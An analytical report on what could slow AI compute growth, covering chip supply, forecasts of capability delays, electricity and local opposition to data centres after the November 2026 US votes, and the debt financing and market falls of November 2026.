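Other companies are using the remaining chips or have rented them under long contracts. Google and Meta need many of theirs to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Anthropic got extra compute quickly in 2026 by agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. That is almost as much as OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2025. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much compute.

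Once developers can no longer increase their share, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year to sustain growth of 4× a year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop otherwise, because even constant spending would keep adding chips, and each generation would be better than the last.

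### What slower compute growth would do to capability

Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out how much a compute slowdown would delay AI, using METR's time horizon as the measure of capability. In their model, finding better methods also takes compute. If ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, the long-run result is

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ measures how much the time horizon lengthens when training compute increases and methods stay the same. λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth means doublings per year, so a fall from 4× to 2× a year halves it. Because γ, λ and β are constants in this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

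The team checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share methods and differ mainly in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by roughly 2.8. The fit was good, but the gains levelled off a little among the largest models, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly.

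Whitfill and colleagues projected AI progress by applying the past ratio between OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons to the company's spending plans to 2030. In those plans, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend implied. An 80% success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than that trend implied.

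Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, that takes 2.2 years, and at half that rate it takes 4.4 years. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, rising from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

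The most debatable assumption is that compute limits research and labour does not. This rules out the main reason others expect acceleration, which is that AI systems could speed up research without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with halving compute growth cutting the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change it much more, because their number could grow far faster than a company's staff.

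Evidence since the study also counts against strict proportionality. METR now estimates that the horizon is growing twice as fast as before, and there is no sign that compute growth doubled too. Better reinforcement learning or AI assistance could explain the difference, but the model does not include either as a separate cause. The study is more convincing as an estimate of the delay to expect if compute remains the main limit on research than as a forecast for the years after 2028.

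### The slowdown that CSET predicted in 2022

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, made an earlier prediction that compute growth would slow. The compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this continued, training the largest model would cost about $13 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year by June 2026. Even if the compute available for a dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027.

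Lohn and Musser reached a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 training one model would take every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They also expected that splitting a model across many processors would cause congestion as the processors exchanged data. They thought the trend would break within two or three years and suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for 2020.

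The forecast of slower growth was right, since training compute has grown only about 5× a year since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. If the old trend had continued, the largest run would have used roughly 900 times as much. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described the same slower growth in the early 2020s.

The slower growth still allowed large gains, and engineers handled congestion between chips better than some experts had feared. One of the largest models of 2021 trained on 4,480 chips, while xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 for Grok 3. Developers also spent far more than the comparison with the search for the Higgs boson suggested was likely, though not on single models. OpenAI plans to spend nearly four times the cost of that search on compute in 2026, spread over experiments, training and serving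 customers.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected researchers to turn from ever larger general models to specific applications, and thought OpenAI had already begun to when it adapted GPT-3 into Codex, a tool for writing code. But OpenAI went on to train GPT-4 and other general models, which proved useful for many of those applications. Lohn and Musser also doubted that better algorithms could fully make up for slower growth in compute, but AI capabilities improved faster from 2024, after developers turned to reinforcement learning.

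## Electricity supply and local opposition to data centres

Electricity could limit the growth of compute even after chip factories catch up with demand, because new power plants, power lines and permits can take longer than building the data centre itself. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW) uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and AI companies are building several sites of that size or larger.

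### How much power data centres use

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity used. Its main forecast for 2030 is about 945 TWh, according to International Business Times' *Electricity is Emerging as the Next Constraint on America's AI Race* (2026). In the United States, data centres would use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, a rise of 130%, and could account for nearly half of the growth in electricity demand by then.

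Builders now plan much more than this forecast implies. The IEA expects annual use to rise by 530 TWh over six years, from 415 to 945 TWh, which is equivalent to about 60 GW of extra average demand. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that the world will add about 50 GW of data centres in 2027, and that the United States alone will add 62 GW in 2028. If those sites drew 60% of their capacity on average, together they would use about 590 TWh a year, more than the IEA's whole six-year increase.

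Either the IEA's forecast is too low or many of the sites will open late. There is some evidence of delays. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press reports, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term. It also lists shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid capacity.

### How a site gets power

Most data centres connect to the public grid. The developer applies to the local utility, which checks whether its lines, substations and power plants could carry the extra load at peak demand. If they could, the site may need little more than a new substation. Otherwise, the utility may have to build new high-voltage lines, which the IEA estimated in 2025 take four to eight years in advanced economies. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that large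 sites might wait up to seven years for a connection.

Developers also have to wait for new power plants. By late 2025, GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had sold its production through 2028, so a developer that orders a large turbine now will probably not have it running before the end of the decade. Solar farms are quicker to build, but data centres run day and night, so they need storage or another source of power after dark.

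Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity on site, often with smaller gas turbines or engines that are easier to get. xAI used mobile gas turbines to start Colossus quickly. Developers still need a gas supply and, in the United States, an air permit.

Batteries can help a data centre connect to the grid sooner. Grids are built to meet demand in the few busiest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) estimated that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand within their existing peaks if the new customers went without 0.25% of their yearly electricity at the busiest times. For a data centre, that is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year. It could use batteries or generators at those times, or pause work that isn't urgent. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks on particular power lines, so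 a given site might still be unable to connect quickly.

### The cost of electricity and the cost of waiting

A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.76 TWh of electricity, which costs about $700 million at $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh).

The chips and buildings cost far more. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in August 2025 that a 1 GW AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. Suppose the total is $55 billion, with $40 billion spent on chips and other computing equipment that lasts five years, and $15 billion on buildings, cooling and electrical equipment that last fifteen. Spread over those lifetimes, the computing equipment costs $8 billion a year and the rest costs $1 billion, before interest. The table adds the cost of electricity at three prices.

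| Electricity price per MWh | Yearly electricity bill | Share of the site's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0.7 billion | 7% |
| $160 | $1.4 billion | 13% |
| $240 | $2.1 billion | 19% |

Doubling the electricity price from $80 to $160 would raise the yearly cost of the site by about 7%. If chips continue to deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, about two months of improvement would offset the increase.

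Waiting for electricity costs a data centre's owner much more than paying a high price for it. If the building is finished and the chips are installed but the power is late, the owner loses about $750 million of the chips' useful life every month, which is more than a year's electricity bill. Paying three times the usual price for electricity for five years would cost an extra $7 billion, while leaving the site idle for one year would lose $9 billion. A developer that expects a delay can buy the chips later or install them elsewhere, but it then loses the revenue or research that the site would have produced.

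Expensive electricity is therefore unlikely to slow AI much, but delays in getting it could. *Thank God For Data Centers*, from the investor's newsletter Not Boring, describes developers paying extra for new technologies that can deliver power sooner, because any single input is a small part of a project's cost.

### Can developers always find a way round the grid?

The best reason to think that the grid will not stop developers is that they are willing to pay, and their record so far is good. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW of projects in areas with local restrictions faced a delay. Most of the other projects had legal protection or would not need the affected permits until the restrictions expired.

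But some ways of getting power without the grid depend on equipment that is also scarce. One developer can get a turbine sooner by outbidding another, but the industry as a whole won't get more turbines until factories expand. Nearly half of US data centre projects belong to first-time developers, according to a Bloomberg column summarised by The Week, and these developers may be less able to deal with such problems.

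On-site power also needs government approval. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a legal step to protect itself from the cost of delay or cancellation. Texas stopped issuing environmental permits for data centres on 21 September 2026, which also delayed on-site power. Developers with enough money can often move up the queue for a grid connection, but money helps less when a state has stopped issuing the permit they need.

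### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, US voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the data centres in 40. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes this count from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, and from results that CNBC gathered. The measures were in ten states, with 21 in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

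These measures differ in how much they restrict. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that five Ohio communities approved complete bans and four others banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the seven votes in Illinois were advisory. Bloomberg Economics had a slightly higher count of 46 restrictive measures that had passed or were on track to pass, including at least 17 outright bans, according to Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*.

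Opposition had spread quickly. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local measures for the year. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that communities turned to the ballot after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium.

Many places that vote on data centres already have a disputed project and organised opponents, so they are not a random sample. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 GW, voters also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. But opposition extends beyond places with disputed projects. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

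It is less clear how much the issue decided elections. In the same poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Associated Press' *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that data centre regulation was not among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, since a voter can call several issues major and the poll asked about AI as well as data centres. Campaigns thought the issue mattered enough to spend more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres.

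The elections for governor probably matter more to developers than the local measures do. A developer that loses a vote in one town can look for another site nearby, but a state can stop issuing permits everywhere within its borders. New York imposed a one-year moratorium in July, and supporters of AI feared it would encourage other states to do the same, as Long and Webb (2026) reported at the time in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*. In November, candidates who wanted a pause won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

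### How much construction the pauses could delay

The most widely quoted estimate is that 41% of planned US data centre capacity is in states that back a pause. Thomas (2026) based it on the project tracker of Cleanview, a market research company, in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. Palihapitiya (2026) repeats the figure in *How Will the Midterms Affect the U.S. Data Center Buildout?* but gives a range of forecasts for the actual delay. The table shows how much the estimates depend on what is counted.

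| Estimate | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 41%, or 159 GW | Thomas | Planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause |
| About 45% | Goldman Sachs, cited by Stanciuc | Planned capacity in states likely to restrict data centres |
| About half | Bloomberg, cited by MacCarthy and Klaus | Proposed additions that could face stricter local scrutiny and opposition |
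| 3–15 GW | Forecasts cited by Palihapitiya | Delayed capacity |

The reported number of states varies. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted twelve where the winning or leading candidate had called for a data centre pause, but some of those races were still undecided.

The percentages are large partly because developers announce many projects they will never build. If 159 GW is 41% of planned capacity, the total is about 387 GW. Running all of it continuously would take nearly 3,400 TWh a year, roughly four-fifths of the electricity the United States now uses. Pausing a project with no customer or power supply would change little.

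The pauses also apply mainly to new projects. Thomas thinks the 57 GW already under construction nationwide is less at risk. SemiAnalysis found that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in its top 20 states was under construction before the election, but most of the capacity due in 2028 was not.

#### Pauses and conditions

Barkin and colleagues distinguish between candidates who want a pause and those who want conditions, such as a study of water use or payment for grid upgrades. A developer can pay to meet a condition and keep building, but it can only wait for a pause to end. By the arithmetic above, developers could afford most conditions.

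Before the election, SemiAnalysis calculated that about 30 GW of the data-centre capacity due in 2028 would be in states with a pro-pause governor if every pro-pause candidate won, and 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate won each race. The result was much closer to the higher figure because Texas, which elected a pro-pause governor, accounts for about 18 GW, nearly 30% of the 62 GW that the firm expects nationwide that year.

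Texas has the most capacity at risk, and its permit freeze could last well into 2027. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who imposed it, could have lifted it after two reviews, including an audit of grid applications due on 10 December. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him, wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections for communities and household bills. If the freeze lasted until the regular session ends on 31 May 2027, it would run for about eight months in total, or nearly a year if permits had to wait for the new laws to take effect. Republicans still control the state senate, so Hinojosa will need a deal with them.

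Some developers can absorb such a delay if they don't need the missing permit immediately. Others could be held up even after starting construction, for example if they still need an air permit for their generators. Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4 GW project under construction in Texas, is meant mainly to serve Anthropic, so the outcome matters directly to a frontier developer.

A delay of 3–15 GW equals about two and a half weeks to three months of US construction at the pace SemiAnalysis expects in 2028. This would be a noticeable setback, but far smaller than a 41% cut. The delay could grow if more states adopt or renew pauses. For now, most governors have promised to write new rules and then let construction resume. In Ohio, for instance, Amy Acton wants developers to pay their full utility costs and supply their own energy, but Republicans control both chambers of the legislature.

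### Household electricity prices

Electricity bills are among the main reasons for local opposition to data centres, along with water, noise and land use. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites research published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, which found that data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. Slow Boring, a US politics newsletter, argues, however, that data centres need not raise prices under reasonable policies.

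New demand from data centres can make electricity more expensive for everyone by using up spare generating capacity. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power plants to meet peak demand. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres.

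But new customers also help to pay for the existing network. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, which works out at $100 per MWh. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of demand. If the network needs no new equipment, the cost falls to $83 per MWh. If it needs upgrades that cost $400 million a year and all customers share the bill, the cost rises to $117. If the data centre pays for the upgrades itself, other customers pay no more than before.

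A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found that growing demand had tended to reduce average electricity prices in US states in the preceding years. This is evidence that spreading network costs over more demand can lower prices, but many grids had more spare capacity in that period. As spare capacity runs out, prices are more likely to rise, and the rules about who pays for upgrades matter more.

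Such rules are also the most promising way to reduce opposition without stopping construction. Developers have begun to offer credits towards household bills, and SemiAnalysis expects them to end up paying anyway for the infrastructure they need. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that sets the terms on which the main utility supplies data centres. *AI's blue state reckoning is growing* (Hem, 2026) reports that Democrats are preparing tougher laws on energy, water and local oversight in six more states, where they now control the governorship and the legislature. Better terms for households would not settle every dispute, though. The Associated Press reports that ranchers in Texas told a successful candidate that they feared for their water.

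### What companies would do with too little power

If power is scarce in one place, developers can build elsewhere, including abroad. Training is especially easy to move because it does not need to be near customers. But other countries have limits too. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review, and that by August 2026 many jurisdictions around the world had moratoriums on construction.

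Developers would also try to get more compute from each unit of electricity. Epoch AI has estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. If that continues, world compute can grow 2.5× a year only if its power supply grows about 1.8× a year. If the power supply grew only 1.4× a year, compute would grow about 2× a year, and a tenfold increase would take 41 months instead of 30. This calculation treats all chips as equally efficient, but companies short of power could gain more by replacing their oldest chips. A shortage of chips has the opposite effect, and led Meta to keep older data centres running.

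More efficient models would help in the same way, by producing the same answers with less computation. Croucher suggests that frontier models may need less compute than expected, and therefore fewer data centres. Developers already have a strong reason to make models cheaper to run, but a power shortage would make this more urgent, because using less power per answer would let them serve more customers from the same site.

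They would also have to choose between training and inference. A single training run is a minor part of the problem. If each chip in the earlier cost example uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 97 gigawatt-hours, which a 1-gigawatt site could supply in about four days.

Experiments and inference (running models for customers) both use a lot of compute, so they would compete for the available power. MacCarthy and Klaus expect developers to favour inference because it earns money, but running fewer experiments would slow the search for better training methods. When the grid is busy, a company can save an experiment's progress and pause it, but it can't easily pause inference because customers expect answers straight away.

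## Investment, debt and the market falls of November 2026

Developers increasingly rely on lenders and new shareholders to fund chips, electricity and experiments. If these investors lose confidence, spending on AI could slow even where chip factories and power grids could support more. This began to look possible in November 2026, when AI shares fell steeply twice in three weeks.

### The investment cycle

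The cycle begins when a developer such as OpenAI, citing its fast-growing sales, forecasts higher revenue and signs contracts to rent computing capacity for several years. A cloud company borrows against those contracts from banks and bond investors, orders chips and builds a data centre. Nobody can tell whether the forecast was right until the data centre opens a year or two later.

If customers pay as much as the forecast assumed, the developer pays its rent, the cloud company repays its lenders, and the next loan is easier to get. If they pay less, the developer rents less as soon as its contract allows. Lenders ask for higher interest or more collateral, the cloud company cuts its next order, and chip makers sell less. Investors then lower their forecasts for other AI companies too, including some whose customers are still paying.

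The cycle can also reverse before any customer leaves, because share prices depend on expectations. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes current valuations as dependent on very ambitious earnings expectations. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB thinks worries about financing or competition from cheaper models could undermine them.

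### What the equipment has to earn

How much revenue is enough depends on how long the equipment lasts and on the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders together require. If equipment earns the same amount every year, that amount must be at least

yearly earnings = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years the equipment stays in use. The table applies this to $100 billion of equipment.

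| Cost of capital | Equipment lasts six years | Equipment lasts four years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $21.6 billion a year | $30.2 billion a year |
| 10% | $23.0 billion a year | $31.5 billion a year |
| 12% | $24.3 billion a year | $32.9 billion a year |

At an 8% cost of capital, the owner needs to earn about $22 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs if the equipment lasts six years, and about $30 billion if it lasts four. Raising the cost of capital to 12% adds much less to that requirement than shortening the equipment's life by two years.

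Earnings are unlikely to stay level, because old chips have to compete with new ones. If new chips keep delivering 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, the rent for an old chip should fall by about a third a year. At 8%, $100 billion of chips would then have to earn about $44 billion in their first year, even if they ran for six years. The chip shortage has kept rents from falling so far, and they rose in early 2026, but owners can't count on that once supply catches up. In 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development as a reason.

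#### Gartner's estimate

The research firm Gartner (2026) published the best-known estimate of the shortfall in October. It expects AI providers to spend about $7 trillion on infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, but no more than $3.6 trillion of related revenue to reach the owners of the data centres. Most of what customers pay for AI goes to companies that sell models and applications, as Hong (2026) explains in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*. Gartner calculates that the owners need $8.5 trillion by 2030 to cover their spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. It warns that more than $3.5 trillion of the spending could be at risk of a write-down, in which a company reduces the recorded value of its equipment.

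The gap between $8.5 trillion and $3.6 trillion makes the problem look larger than it is. The $8.5 trillion is more than the entire $7 trillion of spending, even though equipment bought in 2030 will keep earning for years. A fairer comparison would use the amount the equipment should have earned by the end of 2030 to be on course. Suppose yearly spending rises from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.9 trillion in 2030, still totaling $7 trillion, and equipment starts earning halfway through the year of purchase.

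| Cost of capital | Needed by the end of 2030 if equipment lasts six years | Needed if it lasts four years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $3.3 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| 12% | $3.7 trillion | $4.8 trillion |

Owners still have to pay running costs out of the $3.6 trillion. On these assumptions, they would come close to breaking even or fall somewhat short if their equipment lasts six years, and would fall well short if it lasts four, though by much less than $4.9 trillion. Gartner doesn't expect returns to reach 12% before the end of 2032, but it does not rule out good returns after that.

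#### Revenue so far

Nvidia's sales are a good measure of how much companies are spending. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November, more than double that of a year earlier. But its revenue is mostly other companies' capital expenditure, so it is poor evidence of what the final users of AI will pay.

Sales by the frontier developers are better evidence. In 2025, the investor dcahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that only artificial general intelligence could justify the data centres that companies were then proposing. At the time, ChatGPT was bringing in about $12 billion a year and Anthropic a little over $5 billion. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about six times as high. The argument also relied on the view that model progress had tapered off, but most measures now show that it had sped up.

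Costs have grown quickly too. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Its compute commitments for 2026 were about $50 billion, so revenue would have to more than double to cover compute alone.

Reported losses are a poor guide to how long such companies can keep going, because a company that loses money can continue to buy compute until it runs out of cash and nobody will supply more. The Information reported that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 but used only $2.5 billion in cash. Much of the difference came from an accounting rule that requires a company to record a loss when certain investors' stakes rise in value. Most of Anthropic's reported loss was also an accounting effect, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026).

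### From profits to debt

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mainly from the profits of their other businesses, such as advertising and software. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted that AI investment would outgrow those profits and that companies would turn to debt, with a fast-growing share coming from private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks). The paper, written for the Bank for International Settlements, rated the risk to the financial system as moderate, but noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in the debt market.

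By November, much of this had happened. Croucher reports that the ECB found free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 at most US hyperscalers. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure. A company that brings in $150 billion and spends $180 billion on data centres has to find the other $30 billion by borrowing, selling shares or using savings. It may still report a profit, because accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years. The ECB cites forecasts that the largest US technology companies will spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030, so borrowing is likely to grow.

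#### Commitments outside the accounts

The ECB analysed this borrowing separately in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026). According to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the ECB estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets, well above their recorded liabilities. The US Federal Reserve used a different method and counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. Its total covers leases that have not started, contracts that require payment whether or not the company uses the capacity, and promises to compensate owners if their assets lose too much value.

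Meta built its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture that was 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. This kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. US accounting rules also let a tenant leave a lease out of its liabilities until it starts using the building.

The $4 trillion differs from ordinary loans because companies will pay it over many years and receive computing capacity in return. The total may also count some capacity twice. The ECB's sample includes both Anthropic and cloud companies that supply it, so if Anthropic promised to rent a data centre and its cloud supplier promised to lease the same building, both promises would add to the total. But each company must still keep its promise if demand is lower than expected. In that case, the ECB expects the full debt to appear gradually on the companies' balance sheets and lower their credit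 ratings.

Some loans also last longer than the chips they pay for. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion for chips at 8% and repays it in equal instalments over ten years. It would still owe about $49 billion after six years, when the chips might be worth very little. It would have to keep paying for the old chips while it borrowed again to replace them.

#### Suppliers that finance their customers

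If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a cloud company that spends the money on Nvidia chips, Nvidia records $10 billion of sales even though no end user has paid for anything. The cloud company may later earn the money back from its own customers. Until then, sales figures overstate independent demand, which is why the ECB worries about this kind of circular financing.

Profits can be misleading too. Lichtenberg notes that Alphabet and Amazon have recorded income from the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic. If Anthropic's value fell, they could record losses on those stakes even while their cloud businesses grew.

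Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote on 6 November that the hyperscalers' large bond sales had made borrowing more expensive for them in both dollars and euros, with only small, temporary effects on similar bonds from other companies. Oracle is in a weaker position because it has no other business profitable enough to pay for its data centres. The economist Baker (2026) writes in *The AI Bubble* that investors now demand interest rates on Oracle's bonds similar to those they demand from companies with a high risk of default.

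### The market falls

AI shares were already under pressure before November. In September the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years. Shares in CoreWeave, which relies heavily on debt, fell 17% in mid-October, and shares in similar companies fell too. Anthropic, which was preparing its first public share sale, had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion but lowered its target to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

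On 4 November, the day after the US elections, the wider market had its best post-midterm rally in 44 years. AI shares were already falling, and on 5 November the rest of the market fell too. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%. This was the Nasdaq's largest one-day fall since April 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total loss at about $3 trillion and reports that chip shares led the decline.

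A week later, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a personal scandal. Nvidia reported strong results the following week, but its shares still fell.

Anthropic went ahead with its sale and began trading on 19 November, the first major AI developer to do so. It initially raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion set by SpaceX in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including extra shares for the banks that managed the sale, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Radar Digital reports that seven large technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares privately.

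Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the sale price, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day, a Friday, the whole market fell heavily and Anthropic's shares lost about 8.5%. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its worst since March 2020. Companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in value.

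On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, its shares jumped, and US stock futures rebounded sharply. It was too early to tell whether the falls were over, and an investment strategist told NPR that AI shares could stay out of favour through 2027. Political scrutiny of Nvidia also continued. On 3 December, Huang told senators he believed smugglers were diverting computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

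### Why share prices fell

MacCarthy and Klaus attribute the crash to weak returns on AI investment rather than to the elections. Events partly support them, since Gartner's estimate, CoreWeave's fall and Anthropic's lower target all came before the vote or had causes other than regulation. But Gartner's estimate was a forecast and did not show that customers were leaving. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, and the ECB found that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept up with expectations. Investors were therefore more worried about future returns than disappointed by current ones.

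Higher interest rates help explain why these worries became more pressing. They make borrowing more expensive and reduce what distant profits are worth today. If investors require 8% a year, $100 of profit in ten years is worth about $46 now. If they require 10%, it is worth about $39, a sixth less. The same increase reduces the value of a profit due next year by only about 2%. AI companies depend on distant profits more than most, and many also need to borrow. By late November, the US government was paying nearly 5% to borrow for ten years, and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. But rates had been rising since September, so they don't explain why shares fell so sharply on 5 November.

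The elections explain that date better. Candidates who wanted to pause data centres had just won in several states, which gave investors a specific reason to expect fewer sites. A pause would reduce chip makers' sales, but owners of existing data centres might charge more. Chip shares led the fall, which fits this explanation but also fits a general fear of overinvestment. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) cautions that market coverage did not establish the election as the only cause.

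Nvidia's troubles came too late to explain the first fall, but they made the second one worse. The company began 2026 worth about $4.5 trillion and, by Baker's figures, had lost about a third of that by 20 November. Its 23% fall in the last week would account for roughly $0.9 trillion, less than a quarter of the Nasdaq's loss. Other large technology stocks also fell that week: Alphabet by 10.3%, Microsoft by 7.5% and Amazon by 7.4%. The market was also vulnerable because so much of its value was in a few technology companies. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that the ECB called this concentration "extreme".

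These causes most plausibly acted together. High valuations and growing debt made AI companies sensitive to bad news, rising rates made them more sensitive, and the bad news came from the elections and Nvidia's crisis. Over the year as a whole, shares in companies that rely on debt had fallen most, with Oracle down 48% and CoreWeave down 45%, compared with 33% for Nvidia. This supports Croucher's view that investors were reacting less to the technology than to how companies were paying for it.

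### When a market fall would slow capabilities

When a company's share price falls, it keeps its cash but has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. To raise $100 billion, a company worth $2 trillion has to sell shares equal to 5% of its value, while one worth $1.3 trillion has to sell 7.7%. Existing shareholders would rather avoid the extra dilution, but a developer that expects compute to be valuable will probably accept it. Losing access to the market altogether would be much worse.

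#### Cancelled orders and less research

Companies that rent out chips and need to refinance their debt are the most exposed. If lenders refuse, such a company may cancel orders or stop building, which would delay the computing capacity that AI developers are waiting for. Developers that rely more on borrowers like CoreWeave face a greater risk of delay. Hyperscalers can keep building with their other income, but their shareholders may want them to spend less. The investment manager Richard Saperstein told Reuters that slower spending could free up cash at these companies and make the AI investment cycle last longer.

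A developer that can't raise money would probably cut experiments before inference, as it would if power were short. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that lost a quarter of its research compute but kept the same staff and AI tools would find better methods about 12% more slowly. That would be noticeable, but much smaller than a typical percentage fall in AI shares during 2026.

The longest delay could come from chip factories. TSMC and the memory makers are expanding because their customers have promised to buy more. If those customers cancelled, the manufacturers might postpone new factories, as they did after the last downturn. Developers would notice little at first because existing factories would keep running. Two to four years later, developers might face another chip shortage, even if investors had long since regained confidence.

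#### Contracts, cash and cheaper capacity

Existing commitments protect AI developers for a time. The contracts that worry central banks also oblige companies to keep paying for capacity when markets fall. A half-finished data centre may still be worth completing, because the owner has already spent much of the money and needs a tenant to recover it.

Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion in its public and private share sales just as the market was falling. Even with no revenue, this would cover its compute and infrastructure spending for about three years at the current rate, or about 14 months if that spending kept growing fourfold a year. Its revenue is also large and growing fast, so a few bad weeks in the market are unlikely to change its research plans for 2027. Developers that did not raise money before the fall have less protection.

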